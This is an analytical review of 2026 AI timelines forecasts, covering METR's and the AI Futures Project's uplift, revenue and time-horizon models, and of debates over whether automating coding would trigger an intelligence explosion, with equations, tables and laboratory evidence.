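In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa objected to relying on time horizons at all. One of the December model's 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, and changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. titotal had made the same complaint about superexponential growth in an earlier model, though the December model was much more careful. Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give a narrower range of dates.

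Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and two main equations:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* · (ln(*CS*) − ln *E*))

In the first equation, *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *S*′ is its rate of improvement, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining 1 − *f*, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β reflects how improvements get harder to find as software gets better. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *CS* is effective compute, *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly capability turns into automation.

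Kwa's range for *v* implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, that increase would take 7 to 20 months. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, assuming no superexponential growth in time horizons. This automation covers AI research and development as a whole, including the choice of experiments, so the date isn't a forecast for the AC and doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's AC date, which is four years earlier.

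### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project had accepted much of this by August. That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive, one from coding uplift and one from revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the *extra* speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which the AC arrives and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

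*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the AC would arrive around May 2028. If today's uplift is instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the AC would arrive after about 44 months, in 2030.

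| Uplift today | Doublings to reach 20 | Months if doubling takes 5 months | Months if doubling takes 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's follow-up) | 8.9 | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 (high end of METR's follow-up) | 6.6 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 4.2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April survey) | 2.7 | 13 | 9 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys. The unadjusted survey results imply about 2 months, but the AI Futures Project corrected for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its release date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to other researchers, including Lifland, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

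The threshold matters much less than it does with time horizons. The full model puts the AC at an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. The starting point matters far more. At the slower pace, the available measurements give forecasts that are 31 months apart between the top and bottom rows. The 2025 trial can't serve as a starting point because its extra speed is negative. Small uplifts are a particular problem because the difference between 1.04 and 1.08 is hard to detect in a trial, but it is a doubling of the extra speed and shifts the forecast by five months.

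For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue and guesses how much that developer would be earning when the AC arrived. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute an AC needs. They share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power. The same people also chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before setting the uplift inputs. Brendan Halstead, the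 third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

### Is reality keeping pace with AI 2027?

Kokotajlo also forecast without the model by comparing real events with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

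Some of the rise comes from changes in the grading, because the AI Futures Project had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power by August. The average also combines measures that vary widely in how relevant they are to coding. AI's effect on the speed of software research, one of the most relevant, was much further behind than the others, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated that effect at the scenario's start. The overall pace of 75% is therefore good evidence that AI 2027 got the general direction right, but a poor basis for predicting when the AC will arrive.

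The August update also made explicit that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had previously assumed this, while its supplementary materials implied the opposite. If the AC arrives before a forecaster's median, the forecast was too late. But if governments or companies slow AI down and the AC arrives after the median, scoring the forecast requires an estimate of when the AC would have arrived without the slowdown. Lifland's overall forecast of April 2025 accounted for geopolitics, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

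### The November revision

In November 2026 the forecasts moved again, this time mainly because of an assessment by METR rather than time horizons or a survey. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

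Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

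| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The bottom two rows are for a harder milestone, the SAR, which does a company's coding and also chooses its experiments. Anyone who expects an SAR in 2027 should therefore expect an AC by then too. This implies that Lifland's forecast for the AC moved at least two and a half years earlier over seven months.

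The forecasters checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027. That date moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because progress had then accelerated more slowly than in the typical run.

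METR's estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where Redwood Research found AI's abilities furthest ahead of its usefulness in ordinary work. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the total speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.23, about what the forecasters had assumed for May.

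## Whether automating coding would set off an intelligence explosion

AI 2027 treats the superhuman coder as the start of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI software and the improved AIs then make further improvements faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no increase in training compute in their takeoff forecast, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while new chip designs take a long time to produce at scale. They estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how many times faster AI would make the work (the progress multiplier).

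| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date if the SC arrives in March 2027 | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years |
| SAR | 25 | July 2027 | 19 years |
| SIAR | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | April 2028 | |

The four years in the first row leave out a 15% chance that the first SC already has the other skills of a researcher, so that the SAR arrives with it. Between milestones the multiplier rises exponentially. If it goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂, then *T* years of human work take

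*T* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

years. Four years shrink to about five months, 19 years to less than four months and 95 years to two, so 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The ranges are very wide: the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The multipliers that Lifland and Jurkovic used for the SC were uncertain too, with 80% intervals of 2 to 20 around Jurkovic's 5.5 and 2.5 to 40 around Lifland's 8.5.

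### Free code and the pace of research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes a share *p* of research time and becomes *s* times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If coding is half of research time, making it instant only doubles the pace, and the hundredfold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume gives 1.98. A fivefold gain needs coding to be 80% of research time, and Lifland's 8.5 needs 88%.

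Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. But they argue that researchers would reorganise their work once code took almost no effort to write. Today, a team that normally gets 20% of a company's compute would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast with all of it, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code for the next experiment. With an SC and all the compute, it could work about five times as fast. The company as a whole gains only if this team's project is worth more than the ones it displaces, so they put the benefit at a factor of 1.5 to 3.

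They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for wasting less compute on bugs and on runs that should have stopped early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They then multiply by 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Together, all the factors give 5.8, which they lower to 5. The low ends multiply to 1.9 and the high ends to 18.

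The reply is right that today's division of time doesn't set the limit. But multiplying guessed factors seems to produce numbers that are too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied factors for the SAR, they got 417, thought this implausible, and settled on 25 after looking at surveys. One of those surveys asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working at 30 times the speed. Their direct answers averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate factors multiplied to about 14. If the SC's 5.8 is inflated by the same ratio, the true figure is about 2, which is what the simple calculation gives when coding is half the work. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help an SC would give with choosing experiments.

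With a multiplier of 2, going from the SC to the SAR would take about nine months instead of five, provided that the SAR still multiplied progress by 25. The delay to the explosion would be this short because most of the acceleration comes as the AI picks up the rest of a researcher's skills. The forecast therefore depends more on how soon those skills follow, and on whether research then runs short of something else, than on how much fast coding speeds up research.

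### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. How badly a shortage of chips would hold back a huge AI workforce depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into research effort *F*:

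*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. If compute and labour have equal weights and equal starting amounts, that ceiling is 2 times the starting effort at σ = 0.5, 5 times at σ = 0.7 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. The SC's multiplier of 5 is therefore possible even if compute is a fairly tight bottleneck, but the SIAR's multiplier of 250 would need σ to be at least 0.89.

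Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from changes in the mix of chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of σ = 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other. But the leading models also grew, so experiments at close to full size became more expensive. If progress depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, the estimate falls to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

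Neither estimate is strong evidence. They rest on only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The choice between the two estimates still matters because, in their model, if σ is below 1, software alone can't produce an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could eventually have set off an explosion without AI.

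The model also starts with an AI that can fully replace human researchers, which an SC can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the earlier period, when some tasks still need people. It treats research tasks as complements, so making agents cheaper helps less and less unless AIs also take over more of the human tasks. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so a company with an SC could face a tighter limit than either model implies.

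Those who think labour can substitute for compute point out that researchers can learn more from a fixed amount of compute by designing experiments more carefully and trying ideas at small scale first. Tom Davidson, whose summary of the compute debate Whitfill and Wu cite, thought fast progress was still quite possible. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all average, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so their ceiling doesn't apply to gains of this kind.

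### Research taste

The AI Futures Project built the later stages of its December 2025 model around this point. After an automated coder arrives, the model tracks AI's research taste until it matches that of the best human researcher, when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. This happens sooner if the automated coder already has good taste, if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows, and if automated coding speeds up research a lot. In the last stage, from the SAR onward, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

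For the last stage, the AI Futures Project asks whether better research taste alone, with no extra compute or coding, would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten take 3.2 years in total, and infinitely many take 3.3. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so ten take 26 years from the same start. Growing compute would shorten that. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The model gave a 26% chance of going from the AC to superintelligence within a year, which Lifland raised to 30%. In the AI Futures Project's later model, automating coding usually does not lead to an explosion as fast as AI 2027's.

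Until 2026 there was little evidence on how good AI's research taste was. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes P-Zero Research's attempt to measure it separately from coding. Each model designs experiments for a set research problem, a coding agent that is the same for every model runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Each of the eight tasks has a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the taste. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had 2.3 times the taste of the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), even though the comparison used the best human attempt at each task. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

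This is strong evidence against the view that humans must supply research taste long after coding is automated. It is less clear how fast the models' taste is improving. By Sherburn's measure, the leading models' taste has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge if scores level off during a run, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the experts' score with much less compute.

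The difference greatly affects the dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the SIAR's taste at about ten times that of the best human researcher (3.25², or 10.6). If P-Zero's experts were as good as the best human researcher, an AI would need another 2.2 doublings to get from 2.3 to 10.6, which would take about seven months at the recent pace or two and a half years at the older one.

Sherburn tests only part of taste, since people supplied the problems. AIs do much worse when they have to pick the problem themselves. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published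 in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but matched its concrete approaches far less well, though a proposal can be good even if nobody has published it. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for a coin toss. An SAR has to choose problems too. A company could supply them for a while, but a few human scientists would then still set the direction, much as they do with the SC in AI 2027.

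### Data and the wider economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, doubt that AI research is a special case. As Kokotajlo and Lifland report their argument, research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and most of the rest comes from giving workers more capital. Automating AI research would also require such a broad range of abilities that ordinary work might be automated first. Given the need for experiments and data, software might improve less than tenfold before the feedback loop died out.

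The last claim depends on *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If *r* is above 1, the loop speeds up by itself. Erdil and Barnett think *r* is probably near or below 1. Davidson estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland use about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years' worth of research would be enough to produce an AI as good as a median researcher, and that humans alone would need five more years to reach the SAR. Those five years would raise total effort by half, or about 0.6 of a doubling, and make research about five times faster, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If they had guessed ten more years instead of five, *r* would have been 2.3.

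They expect a high value because Davidson mainly measured how much less compute newer algorithms need to match old results, which misses abilities that the old algorithms could never have reached with any amount of compute. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure, and the figure of 4 still comes from a guess about how long humans would take.

Data could slow the loop even if *r* is high. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs only 3.7 times. Much of the improvement in data came from better ways to extract and filter text, and an SC could write that software. An SC would help less where a company needed new information from the world, such as the results of slow experiments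 or the judgement of human experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease the shortage, though Lifland was less sure by December 2025 and moved his overall forecast later partly because the new model had no separate limit on data.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first, that the data is readily available to them, and that the work relies on cognitive skills. The early automation of coding supports their argument. Erdil remains unconvinced but doesn't dismiss their view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

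### Evidence from the laboratories

If writing code were the main thing holding research back, companies where AI writes most of the code should already be moving faster. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported in October 2026 that it was not moving faster, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

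This counts against the idea that research speeds up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. It is much weaker evidence about an SC, because about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI could also have helped somewhat while the index stayed steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The News International reported that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement separating help with coding from other help.

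The best evidence on the other side is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration in the company's progress to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the acceleration may have another explanation. A comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before coding agents were very useful. That speed-up came with reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers) to work through problems at length. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities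 accelerated* fits this account, as it found that the earlier speed-up coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

If coding agents were the cause, OpenAI, which also uses them, should have sped up a second time. Its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, did start falling faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

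A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

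The figures also don't show who or what found the improvements. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI is finding the improvements, the fast decline should continue or get steeper.
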